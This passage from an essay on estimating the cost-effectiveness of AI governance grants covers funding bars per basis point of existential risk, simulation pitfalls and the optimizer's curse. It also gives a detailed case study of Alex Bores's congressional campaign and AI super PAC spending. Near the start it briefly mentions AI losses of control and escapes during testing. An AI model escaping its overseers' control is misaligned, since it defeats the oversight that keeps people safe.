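| Share of the benefit that compliance delivers | 25% to 100% | $40m | $10m |
| Risk removed under full compliance | 0.2 to 20 basis points | $200m | $2m |

The last row matters most, so the donor should spend the next week of research on it. Phoning legislative staff would be easier, but they can improve only the first row. The donor could instead ask security specialists how many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI had during testing would have been prevented by an inspector. The law looks weak if the answer is two and much stronger if it is sixty, though someone would still have to judge how much such incidents contribute to existential risk.

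The cost per basis point is $2 billion if every input is at the worst end of its range and $200,000 if every input is at the best end. Both results are very unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction. A simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent, about 90% of the results for this grant fall between roughly $1 million and $360 million, with a median of $20 million. The range is wider if the inputs tend to err in the same direction.

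Squiggle, a programming language from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), lets people write models of this kind in a few lines. QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI* describes a tool that uses a language model to write Squiggle code from a plain-language request. The tool saves time but doesn't supply evidence. QURI had no quantitative measure of how good the results were, and it describes one of its own examples, an estimate that smoking brings $500 to $2,000 a year in social benefits, as clearly overconfident.

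A simulation also makes it easy to average the wrong quantity. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) reports a simulation he made some years earlier for the charity adviser SoGive, which estimated the cost of reducing risk through technical AI safety research. The median cost is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion, because the research achieves almost nothing in a few of the simulated cases and the cost per basis point in those cases is enormous. A donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible should average the risk removed per dollar, which in the same simulation is equivalent to about $7 million per basis point.

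In the inspection example, the average effect is nearly five times the median effect, so using the average lowers the price from $20 million to about $4 million. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the small share of cases in which the law is extremely effective. If the donor picked the top of that range without much thought, the $4 million figure deserves little trust, and it would be wise to check whether the grant still looks good at the median.

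### Where the funding bars come from

A cost estimate means little without a benchmark. The benchmark of $100 million per basis point dates from November 2021, when a researcher who posts as Linch asked EA Forum users how much money they would trade for a one-basis-point cut in existential risk. Linch's own answer was to fund solid projects at about $100 million, to go up to $300 million if time was short, and at $1 billion to fund mainly further research and small trials. Linch started from the price implied by one unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding, then adjusted it for how much money might arrive later.

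Linch used the range of $100 million to $1 billion again in *.01% Fund*, but later added that the figures were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and that the true price of reducing risk was probably higher. Linch also worried that others would copy the figures until they looked like a consensus. NunoSempere reports that Thomas Kwa did work backwards from Linch's answer to produce his own private list of prices. The proposed fund, which never opened, would mainly have supported fields with more "strategic clarity" than AI governance, because Linch thought the basis-point approach might be less useful in governance. That doubt also applies to judging governance grants against the $100 million bar.

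The $3.5 billion bar came from another response to the same question. With seven billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk equaled 700,000 expected deaths, and saving that many lives at about $5,000 each would cost $3.5 billion. However, the bar is an answer to a different question from Linch's.

Open Philanthropy used a still higher figure, valuing saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. It was checking whether very large spending on existential risk could beat its global health grants, and it expected AI work to be cheaper than that.

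| Price per basis point | Price per expected life | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4m | $7 | NunoSempere's bar for funding with enthusiasm |
| $100m | $125 | Linch's answer for solid projects |
| $1bn | $1,250 | Top of Linch's range |
| $3.5bn | $4,375 | Comparison with health charities |
| $20bn | $25,000 | Open Philanthropy's valuation |

NunoSempere thinks existential risk projects have looked more valuable than they are because people confuse different cost-effectiveness bars. One bar is what a life is worth to the people who might lose it, as in Jones's $10 million. Another is what it costs to save a life elsewhere. The relevant bar for choosing among existential risk projects is the cost of the best alternative. He once calculated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a governance grant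 at $2 billion per basis point of risk reduction may beat a health charity and still be a terrible purchase if another group offers the same reduction for $50 million.

He got his $5.4 million bar by imagining that the funders of existential risk work together spend all their money, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, and remove the whole risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. Funders would be very happy with that result, so they should readily fund any project that reduces risk at the same cost per unit. The bar rises with the money available. If a tenth of the roughly $370 billion in charitable assets connected with OpenAI and Anthropic went to existential risk, the same calculation would give about $20 million.

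At the other end, he rejects anything that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point. He gets this limit from an imagined project that employs between 10 million and 100 million people for decades and prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe. Above that price, even all of humanity couldn't afford to solve the problem that way.

Between these limits, he suggests comparing projects with technical AI safety research, which has the median price of $27 million. The comparison depends on his guess that the whole AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. It also uses the average effect of everyone in the field so far, while a donor needs to know the effect of adding one more person. A governance estimate of $20 million would be too close to $27 million to show which work is more cost-effective, since both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

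### Comparison with global health

Cost estimates for global health rest on firmer evidence than those for AI governance. At 800,000 expected lives per basis point, a price of $100 million per basis point is $125 per expected life, and $3.5 billion is about $4,400. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post puts the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities at roughly $5,000. AI governance work looks 40 times as cost-effective as those charities at the $100 million price and about equal at $3.5 billion.

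GiveWell's figure draws on trials that counted deaths, while a governance estimate may include a guess like "two basis points under full compliance". The donor can treat the 40-fold gap as a margin for error. If the true effect of a grant costing $100 million is one-fortieth of the estimate, the grant is only as cost-effective as the health charity. Errors that large are quite possible, since the range for one guessed input in the inspection example spans a factor of 100.

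GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person alive today, so a donor who counts years of life rather than lives might reduce the 40 to about 25 or 30. The 800,000 also applies only to extinction. A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe but might leave most people alive, so a donor who is worried mainly about concentration of power can't use the figure of $125 per life. Counting future generations, on the other hand, can make preventing extinction far more valuable.

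### Working backwards from the bar

Break-even analysis avoids some of the guessing. The donor calculates how well a grant has to work to match the alternative, then judges whether that is plausible, instead of estimating how well it will work. At a bar of $100 million per basis point, the $1 million inspection grant has to remove 0.01 of a basis point. With the middle figures for compliance and effect, the law would remove one basis point, so the grant must raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. To match a health charity that saves a life for $5,000, a grant must remove one basis point per $4 billion, so the inspection grant would need to raise the law's chance of passing by only 0.025 percentage points.

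An effect of 0.05 points, which is one reading of Kang's result for energy lobbying, falls between these targets. The grant would be twice as good as the health charity, but twenty times too expensive to meet the $100 million bar. Two donors who agree on every fact about the grant could therefore still disagree about funding it, because one would otherwise give to malaria prevention and the other to a different AI project.

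The same method works for the whole field. Under the logarithmic model, with $300 million of existing spending and a 5% risk, a doubling has to solve about 0.4% of the problem to meet the $100 million bar, but only about 0.01% to match the health charity. A donor who is unsure whether a doubling would solve 0.1% or 2% of the problem can still conclude that the field beats the health charity on these assumptions, but not whether it beats other existential risk work. One analysis of existential risk projects found that they had to reduce risk by 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or one basis point per $670 million or so, to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. It assumed a risk-neutral donor, and a risk-averse donor would want a larger reduction per dollar.

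### Other tools that funders use

Most grant decisions in this field involve much less arithmetic. A grantmaker with an hour can make an estimate using one figure per link, which is often enough to reject a bad proposal. If the cost is still $10 billion per basis point when every figure is generous, a simulation won't make the proposal worth funding. NunoSempere recommends rough checks like this, along with estimates of intermediate results such as the number of useful conversations with officials. He is more doubtful about scorecards, because a project that scores twice as many points isn't twice as good.

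People have used both quick estimates and Squiggle models to evaluate AI governance work, most thoroughly in estimating what donations to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress could achieve. NunoSempere suggests that GovAI might also be a good candidate for modeling because it explains so clearly how its work is supposed to help, but he didn't build the model.

For fellowships, a funder could run something closer to an experiment by comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly won a place with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference would probably come from the fellowship. A single cohort is too small, but several combined might show whether the programme puts people into government who wouldn't have gone there anyway.

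Under hits-based giving, a funder chooses a portfolio of grants knowing that most will fail, because a few may have very large effects. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in an essay listed with his 80,000 Hours (2018) interview, and Open Philanthropy has applied it to policy work as well as science. Suppose a funder makes ten $1 million grants, of which nine achieve nothing and one removes a basis point of risk. The portfolio costs $10 million per basis point, but someone who judged it by a typical grant would conclude that the money was wasted.

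It is hard to tell a good portfolio of long-shot grants from a bad one. Ten grants in a row will all fail about 35% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Ten failures should therefore make the funder more pessimistic, but they are far from enough to show that the portfolio is bad. A funder who uses this approach should write down beforehand what would count as a hit and how often to expect one. Otherwise, the funder could dismiss any run of failures as bad luck.

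The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software it calls the S-process to combine several people's judgements. Each adviser draws a curve for every applicant, showing how the value of an extra dollar falls as the applicant receives more. The donor draws similar curves to decide how much money to entrust to each adviser. The software then simulates the advisers giving the money away a little at a time, each putting the next dollar where they think it will do the most good.

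The process handles diminishing returns well, and it tends to favour projects that one adviser loves over projects that everybody mildly likes. That probably helps unusual governance proposals, which often divide opinion. But the curves only compare applicants with one another. They don't give a cost per basis point, and they can't show whether the whole batch is better than a health charity.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that simulates global health, animal welfare and existential risk projects with inputs the user can change. The organisation wanted to test whether maximising expected value implies prioritising existential risk above everything else, and it calls the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons. The user defines the model's hypothetical existential risk projects, so a donor could enter figures for a governance campaign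 but would have to supply the evidence for them.

Units are easy to get wrong, as the published record of the model's default settings shows. NunoSempere gives the defaults as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, it is 60 basis points, and the correct cost is about $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The error would make the project look about 80 times cheaper, so it would appear to beat even his most demanding bar when it actually fails the $100 million bar.

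Rethink Priorities commissioned a survey in which Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work and identified 77 organisations. He concluded that advocacy aimed at getting policies implemented was neglected. The survey can help a donor find candidates for funding, but it is not a cost-effectiveness model.

Early attempts to model AI safety spending mostly left out governance. A project summary from the Future of Life Institute proposed to estimate the value of extra resources for AI safety by combining forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, historical evidence on how well people anticipate solutions to future problems, and expert judgement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a simulation of programmes that bring students and professionals into technical research. It measured results in quality-adjusted research-years and did not convert them into basis points. A similar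 model for policy fellowships could count years of useful government service, but it would need some way to distinguish advisers who change rules from those who only attend meetings.

### Why the best estimate is probably too good

A funder who compares many estimates will tend to choose projects whose estimates are too optimistic. Suppose ten applicants would each reduce risk at a true cost of $100 million per basis point, and the funder's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The best-looking applicant will then usually appear to cost about $17 million per basis point, which is six times better than it is, and the funder will have picked it because of that error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every individual estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average do worse than its estimate.

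The problem gets worse with more applicants and rougher estimates, so it is severe in AI governance. It also gets worse when applicants produce their own estimates. In the discussion of *.01% Fund*, a commenter recalls that some funders liked one organisation less because its in-house estimates were too high. The commenter thought this was hard to avoid when people are passionate about their work.

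Linch expected the objection that the fund would end up paying for projects whose claimed benefits added up to saving the Earth ten times over. He replied that funders who rely on verbal arguments have the same problem but don't notice it. That seems right, since a grantmaker who funds the most exciting of fifty proposals is also selecting for exaggeration. Linch added that overpaying for small early projects does limited harm if later funders are more sceptical. This reply is weaker, because later funders may take the first grant as evidence that somebody has already checked the project.

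Karnofsky proposed a correction on GiveWell's blog in 2011. The funder starts with a prior, a belief about how cost-effective such projects usually are, and adjusts it towards the new estimate, by more when the estimate is more reliable. *Evaluation frameworks* similarly recommends judging a project by its estimated marginal impact and the strength of the evidence for it.

The arithmetic is easiest with logarithms to base ten, where $10 million is 7 and $1 billion is 9. Suppose the funder's prior is centred on $1 billion per basis point with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a factor of about three. A new estimate puts a project at $10 million, but with an error of 1.0, a factor of ten. Each figure gets a weight of one divided by its standard deviation squared, so the prior gets 4 and the estimate gets 1:

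corrected figure = (4 × 9 + 1 × 7) ÷ 5 = 8.6

This corresponds to about $400 million per basis point. A project that seemed ten times cheaper than the $100 million bar is now four times too expensive. Even the $400,000 estimate based on ControlAI's and Greenblatt's guesses would rise to about $210 million after correction, if its error were no larger than a factor of ten. Under this prior, an initial estimate that is 25 times lower but equally unreliable only halves the corrected cost.

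A supporter of governance work can fairly object that the prior largely determines the result in advance. A prior centred on $1 billion per basis point with a spread of 0.5 gives a project only about a 2% chance of costing less than $100 million per basis point, before anyone has read the application. With an error of 1.0, the estimate would have to be $10,000 per basis point to bring the corrected figure down to the bar. Hardly any real project could achieve that, so the correction would reject nearly everything while seeming to take the evidence into account. The table shows how other assumptions change the result for the same $10 million estimate.

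| Prior centred on | Spread of the prior | Error of the estimate | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0.5 | 1.0 | $400m |
| $1bn | 1.0 | 1.0 | $100m |
| $1bn | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100m |
| $100m | 0.5 | 1.0 | $63m |

In global health, a funder can base the prior on hundreds of measured programmes. Nobody has measured the cost per basis point of a single governance project, so a prior for this field is another gut feeling, and it may come from the same informal forum answers that produced the bars. But a funder who drops the prior is still assuming something implausible, that a project is as likely to cost $10,000 per basis point as $10 billion.

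A funder can make the correction fairer by writing down the prior before opening the applications and asking someone more optimistic to do the same. If both priors lead to the same decision on the grant, the funder doesn't need to settle which is right. If they lead to different decisions, the funder can try to improve the estimate, because halving its error from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the corrected price from $400 million to $100 million even under the sceptical prior. For the inspection law, that might mean paying a security firm $50,000 to work out which past escapes an inspector would have caught, before committing the other $950,000.

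## A worked estimate and its outcome: the Bores campaign for Congress

People who estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI governance work can rarely compare their figures with a result. A partial exception is an estimate that Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, published on 20 October 2025, the day Alex Bores announced that he was running for Congress. Bores is the New York assembly member behind the RAISE Act, and Neyman tried to estimate how much a donation to Bores's campaign would lower existential risk. Neyman was also an advocate, since he planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000 and urged readers to consider doing the same. But he put a number on every step of his estimate, and some of those numbers could be compared with the election result eight months later.

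### What a donation does to the odds

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so safely Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat. Neyman gave Bores about a 20% chance of winning the primary. The favourite was Micah Lasher, who had worked for both the retiring congressman and the governor. Neyman's best guess was that Lasher would get 35% of the vote and Bores 25%.

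A donation changes the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by fewer votes than the donation wins him. Neyman first used a crude model in which the winner's margin was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 percentage points, so the chance of a margin below one point was one in 30. He assumed that in such a close race Bores had a two-thirds chance of being in the top two and, if he was, a one-half chance of losing. Multiplying the three gives a one-in-90 chance, or 1.1%, that Bores would lose by less than one point. A slightly more careful simulation gave 1.45%. Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote, so 1,000 votes would be a little more than one percentage point, and he put the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.

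He then estimated the cost of a vote. His rule of thumb was that $100 of advertising wins one extra vote in a typical primary, which he based on experts' casual remarks and his own impressions. He tripled it to $300 because Bores would be raising money in one of the richest districts in the country, where additional money would have less effect, and because television time in New York is expensive. At that price, $300,000 wins 1,000 votes and raises Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at a cost of about $190,000 per point.

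Neyman gave early donations more weight than late ones, because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look as if they could win. Political operatives told him early money was worth two to four times as much. They have a reason to exaggerate the urgency, so he used a multiplier of 2 for gifts made in 2025 and 2.5 for gifts on launch day, when campaigns announce their first total. He also reduced his estimate by 10% because a successful fundraiser might provoke more spending by Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation of AI.

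launch day: $190,000 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $85,000 per percentage point

later in 2025: $190,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $105,000 per percentage point

Some evidence supports the early-money multiplier. The political scientist Adam Bonica found in 2017 that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins primaries, though not who wins general elections. But strong candidates also find it easier to raise money early, so the true multiplier could be well below 2.

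### From a seat in Congress to a basis point

In the second half of the estimate, Neyman thought existential risk would be about five percentage points lower if the US government generally made wise decisions on AI than if it generally made unwise ones. He attributed 10% of the government's influence to Congress and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result because he expected about half of Bores's impact to come through other routes, such as a later job in the cabinet.

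5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or two basis points

At $85,000 per percentage point, a hundred points would cost $8.5 million, so the price is $4.25 million per basis point. That is below even NunoSempere's bar of $5.4 million for funding with enthusiasm. The $8.5 million figure only scales up the effect of a small gift, and Neyman wasn't claiming that spending that much would guarantee a win.

Neyman regarded the two halves as equally important, but he had far less evidence for the second. Congress has 535 voting members, so an average member accounts for about 0.2% of it, and the 2% estimate gives Bores about ten times that. Neyman argued that Bores might be the only member who both understood AI safety and made it a priority. Such a member could get a line for safety research into a multi-trillion-dollar budget, improve the wording of other people's bills, and have a serious bill ready when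 the politics changed. This is plausible, but it describes an unusually effective legislator, and new House members usually wait years for much power. It is also hard to say what a Congress that is "2% better" would look like, so nobody could check the figure even after Bores had served a term.

The doubling also depends on some large effects. Neyman estimated that if Bores reached the House, he would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of becoming a cabinet-level official, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president, or about 10% in total. For higher office alone to justify the doubling, it would have to matter about ten times as much as everything Bores did in the House. That could be true of a commerce secretary who oversaw AI policy but is harder to believe of a governor. Neyman also expected a win to encourage other legislators to take on the industry, which could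 account for part of the doubling.

The next table shows what happens to the launch-day price when each guess is cut by three.

| Guess | Neyman's figure | Cut by three | Price per basis point if only this guess is cut | Price if this guess and all those above it are cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of wise US policy on existential risk | 5 points | 1.7 points | $13m | $13m |
| Congress's share of that effect | 10% | 3.3% | $13m | $38m |
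| Improvement in Congress if Bores wins | 2% | 0.67% | $13m | $115m |
| Multiplier for other routes | 2 | 0.67 | $13m | $344m |

The last row is too pessimistic, since a multiplier below 1 would mean that Bores's influence outside the House did harm on balance. If the other routes added nothing, the multiplier would be 1 and the bottom figure would be $230 million. The errors are also unlikely to all point the same way. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. The range is then about $500,000 to $38 million per basis point, and even the top is well below Linch's $100 million.

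All of these prices assume that the seat is worth nothing if somebody else wins it. If Lasher would do a third as much good on AI as Bores, electing Bores adds only two-thirds of the two basis points, and the price rises from $4.25 million to about $6.4 million. Because Bores had described safety as the "pro-innovation position", one commenter worried that he might oppose a ban on frontier AI development more firmly than an ordinary Democrat would. A donor who thinks that only a ban would work therefore has reason to doubt that the 2% is positive.

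Neyman also compared the campaign with fellowships. He guessed that every $500,000 to $1 million spent on fellowships creates one additional career in AI governance, so $8.5 million would create about ten. He thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, but perhaps more than a tenth as much. His figures imply that fellowships might cost up to about $40 million per basis point.

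### Dickens's check

Michael Dickens, who surveyed AI safety organisations for Rethink Priorities, rebuilt the first half of the estimate in Squiggle. He thought the structure was very reasonable. His main criticism was that Neyman had used single figures for the inputs, and he replaced most of them with ranges.

Dickens gives a 50% chance that one percentage point costs between $36,000 and $380,000, a wider range than Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. If the second half of the estimate is unchanged, Dickens's range implies a cost of $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point.

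The most important input by far was the cost of a vote. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on it. One paper put the cost at $145, but it covered elections between 1990 and 2000. An experiment with campaign mail found one extra vote for every 12 households, which would make votes implausibly cheap. He thought $300 sounded about right for New York, but set the upper quartile at ten times the lower one. He thought another five to ten hours of work could narrow the range. He also suspected that the 10% discount for opponents' spending was too small, though he had no evidence for a better figure.

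Dickens pointed out that even a perfect version of this model would give only the cost of changing an election result. A donor wants the cost of preventing extinction, which would also require modeling how a representative affects legislation and how the legislation affects risk. He deferred that work, so his check made the better-supported half of the estimate more credible but not the four guesses in the other half.

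### The price rises during the campaign

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores as its main target. By the following April it had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him, and Neyman revised his figures in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, giving Bores a 30% chance of winning. Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by drawing national newspapers and podcasts to a local candidate whom AI investors were spending millions to stop.

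A donation had nevertheless become a worse buy. In October Neyman had expected $3,500 to win about 12 votes, but now he expected about five, or $700 per vote. Bores had raised more than expected and outside groups were spending much more, so the best uses of money were already funded. The early-money bonus also no longer applied. The only change that made donations more valuable was that a very close result now looked about one and a half times as likely. Altogether, $3,500 raised Bores's chances by "a little over 0.01%", or roughly $300,000 per percentage point. Using the old figure of two basis points, the price per basis point had risen from $4.25 million to about $15 million in six months.

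Neyman still thought this was the best donation available. He had also raised his estimate of what a win would be worth, partly because friends in Washington told him that members of Congress were being advised to avoid the subject for fear of Leading the Future.

### The primary

Bores lost on 23 June 2026. Lasher got 38.9% of the vote and Bores 34.9%, a gap of 4,303 votes out of about 108,000.

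News reports give different totals for the money, mostly because they count different groups. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* put the spending against Bores at more than $8 million, all by Leading the Future, and the super PAC spending for him at more than $19 million. Of the $19 million, over $13 million came from the Public First network, $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and people connected to effective altruism. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, uses the same two totals. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives $21.3 million, but counts only Leading the Future and Public First. Reports after the November elections put Public First's share at about $15 million instead of $13 million, perhaps because they include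 later filings or costs other than advertising.

The "proxy war" label is slightly imprecise. Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and from investors, not from OpenAI itself. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First but, according to Sledge, stipulated that the money couldn't be spent on elections.

Outside groups and donors spent about $18 million to keep Bores out of Congress and $19 million to get him in, and he lost. The $19 million was more than twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him, but Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The race is therefore weak evidence about what happens when one side has a large advantage in money.

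The polls don't settle whether the money helped, either. Transformer notes that an independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, and that every poll in May put the gap at four points or less. Much of the money supporting Bores arrived late, which is consistent with it having helped. But the April poll questioned only 300 people, and a March poll had put Bores five points ahead of Lasher, so the apparent recovery may be mostly noise.

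### What one loss can show

A 20% forecast implies a loss four times out of five, so Bores's loss is only weak evidence against it. Suppose a donor had thought it equally likely that his true chance was 20% or 5%. The loss would lower the probability of the 20% figure from 50% to 46%. Something like twenty similar races would be needed to start to distinguish the two forecasts, since the 20% forecast predicts four wins in twenty and the 5% forecast predicts one. The loss is somewhat stronger evidence against the view that Bores was the favourite.

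Neyman's central guess was that Bores would finish ten points behind Lasher, and Bores finished four behind. Neyman was therefore right that the race could be close, which his estimate depended on. But it wasn't close enough for any ordinary donor to have changed the result, which he had said from the beginning was by far the most likely outcome. His 1.6% implies that a candidate in this position loses by fewer than 1,000 votes about once in 60 races. Nobody can test that on a single race, but someone could check how often it happened in a few hundred past primaries for open seats.

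Another candidate of this kind had lost before Bores. Carrick Flynn, who wanted to work on pandemic prevention, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and finished second of nine candidates. His supporters spent roughly $13 million. *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s congressional bid* suggested that what donors learned from the race might be worth more than it cost. That is hard to accept without knowing which lesson they would otherwise have missed. Two defeats are also too few to show that such campaigns don't work.

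The primary is much better evidence about the cost of a vote. Leading the Future, Bloomberg and the groups supporting Bores together spent at least $37 million. At $300 per vote, that would have been enough to change about 123,000 votes, which is more than the number of people who voted. The cost per vote must therefore rise above $300 well before all the money is spent. The first million dollars pays for staff and for introducing the candidate to people who have never heard of him. By the twentieth million, persuadable voters have seen the same advertisement many times, and most of the rest have made up their minds.

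Neyman said that a campaign's three-millionth dollar is worth less than its millionth. Suppose the logarithmic rule holds, so that the cost of the next vote rises in proportion to what Bores's side has spent, and that the next vote costs $300 when the total is $3 million. It would then cost $700 at $7 million. Bores's campaign had raised about $3.7 million by early June, so with the super PACs his side had around $23 million, and at that total the next vote would cost $2,300. Closing a gap of 4,303 votes would then take about $12 million more. At a constant $300 per vote it would have taken $1.3 million, which one of the super PACs would surely have provided. The rule is only an assumption, but it shows how an estimate can be sensible for a $3,500 gift in October and wrong by a factor of seven or eight for a super PAC in June.

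Leading the Future also spent more than Neyman expected. He had thought it might spend about $2 million if it entered the race, but it spent more than $8 million. His model allowed for donations to Bores provoking opposition, but it left out the donations that attacks on Bores would bring in. Leading the Future's attacks raised far more money for Bores than Neyman's readers could have given, which reduced the value of each reader's gift.

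Bores's supporters may still get some of what they wanted from the seat. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either company, and Rogelberg reports that he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Transformer's account suggests that their platforms overlapped less than that. Bores wanted mandatory reporting, independent safety tests and a possible kill switch, while Lasher committed to a moratorium on data centres, limits on government surveillance and wage insurance for workers. On that account, Lasher is at most a partial substitute for Bores for a donor worried about extinction.

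### Win rates in November

Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53 and Neyman's next-best recommendation, won his race for Congress in November. He was one of 17 congressional candidates Public First supported, ten of whom won. Leading the Future had a higher win rate. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the group's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time.

Public First's $63 million and Leading the Future's $54 million add up to at least $117 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower figure of $79 million from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the researcher Molly White. The tracker's figure covers only House and Senate races, while the networks also paid for state races, including over $2 million for the new governor of Florida. The networks' own totals may also include costs that don't appear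 as spending on a particular candidate. Outside both networks, Meta was funding its own super PACs in Texas and California (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win, so Leading the Future's 85% and Public First's 59% are poor measures of how much each group helped. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Suppose, using invented chances, that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 30% chance. It would then expect about 41 winners without spending anything, which is how many it had. If eight of Public First's candidates had a 90% chance and nine had a 20% chance, it would expect nine winners, one fewer than the ten it had. One extra win could easily be luck, so a donor could learn almost nothing even from Public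 First's result, the better of the two in this example.

Both networks have weaker records in close races. Stan cites a tally in which most of the Republicans they supported in the closest contests lost. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, compared with $50.7 million spent in primaries. Favoring primaries makes some sense if voters are easier to persuade in them, as Kalla and Broockman found. Neyman similarly guessed that winning a vote in a close general election costs about $2,500, because most people will vote for their party whatever they see.

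Measuring the effect of a network's support would require recording each candidate's chance of winning before the network announced it, then comparing the sum of those chances with the number who won. Prediction markets make this possible in some races. On Kalshi, Bores's chances were 10% when Leading the Future attacked him in November 2025 and 31% on the day before the primary. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the spending for him, because the publicity, the endorsements and the campaign itself happened in the same months.

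A candidate may also win with a group's support and then ignore its wishes. The new governor of Florida backed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Wins and losses also don't capture the message the networks were trying to send other politicians. Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and made other politicians wary of crossing the industry. Neyman thought that Leading the Future had picked an underdog so that it could take credit for a defeat that was likely anyway. But the group didn't celebrate the defeat, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who took the silence as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible.

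Leading the Future then lost some of its own support because of the fight. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after his company's employees objected, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. That $25 million is more than the total that super PACs spent supporting Bores. Neither side's donors could have predicted this loss of support, and it is doubtful how much credit any of them deserves for it, but it could easily have mattered more to AI policy than the seat.

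### Hard money and super PAC money

Neyman's estimate applied only to hard money, which goes directly to the candidate. The campaign decides how to use it, so it can hire organisers, hold events or pay for whichever message is working. A super PAC can't coordinate with the candidate, so it has to guess what would help. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* adds that part of a super PAC's budget goes to its own well-paid staff, and that its advertisements can embarrass the candidate. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Super PACs can advertise directly for or against a candidate, as Leading the Future did, so Dickens was mistaken to discount their money on the grounds that they can't.

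Neyman guessed that a super PAC dollar is worth about a quarter as much as a dollar donated early, mostly because super PAC money does little to win endorsements. That ratio raises his launch-day cost of $4.25 million per basis point to $17 million for a super PAC, before accounting for diminishing returns.

The law limits hard money to $3,500 per person for each election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together. Raising Bores's chances by one percentage point at the launch-day price would have taken about 24 people giving $3,500 each. A donor with $1 million could have given only $3,500 of it to the primary as hard money, and would have needed 285 other people to give the maximum to reach $1 million in total. The cheapest opportunity in the estimate was therefore available to a few hundred committed individuals, but not to the large funders who usually ask for figures like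 these.

Transformer found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, including $186,000 to Bores. By the primary, employees of AI companies had given him more than $450,000. A reader of Transformer objected that hard money (direct donations to campaigns) would have to be roughly 20 times as efficient as super PAC money to have the same influence, because super PACs had spent $25 million. That is a fair reason to doubt that hard money will decide many races, but it doesn't change where an individual donor's $3,500 would do more good. If Neyman's ratio is anywhere near right, that money would do more good in the campaign than in a super PAC, at least early on.

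Giving hard money can also hurt the donor's chances of a government job. The government publishes donors' names, and Neyman believed the Trump administration was probably turning down some job applicants because of their donations. He estimated that a record of giving to Democrats had a 10% chance of keeping a technical researcher out of a government job they would otherwise have got, and a 20% chance for a governance researcher. He multiplied the chance that a person would want such a job by how much good they would do in it, as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. His rule was that a technical researcher should give if the product is below 2%, and a governance researcher if it is below 1%. A typical technical researcher might have a 10% chance of wanting the job and be 3% as valuable as Bores, which gives 0.3%, so giving is easily worth it. For a policy researcher in Washington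 with a 50% chance of applying, the same 3% gives 1.5%, and the $3,500 could do more harm through a lost career than good through five or twelve votes.

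## Allowing for opposition and unintended harm

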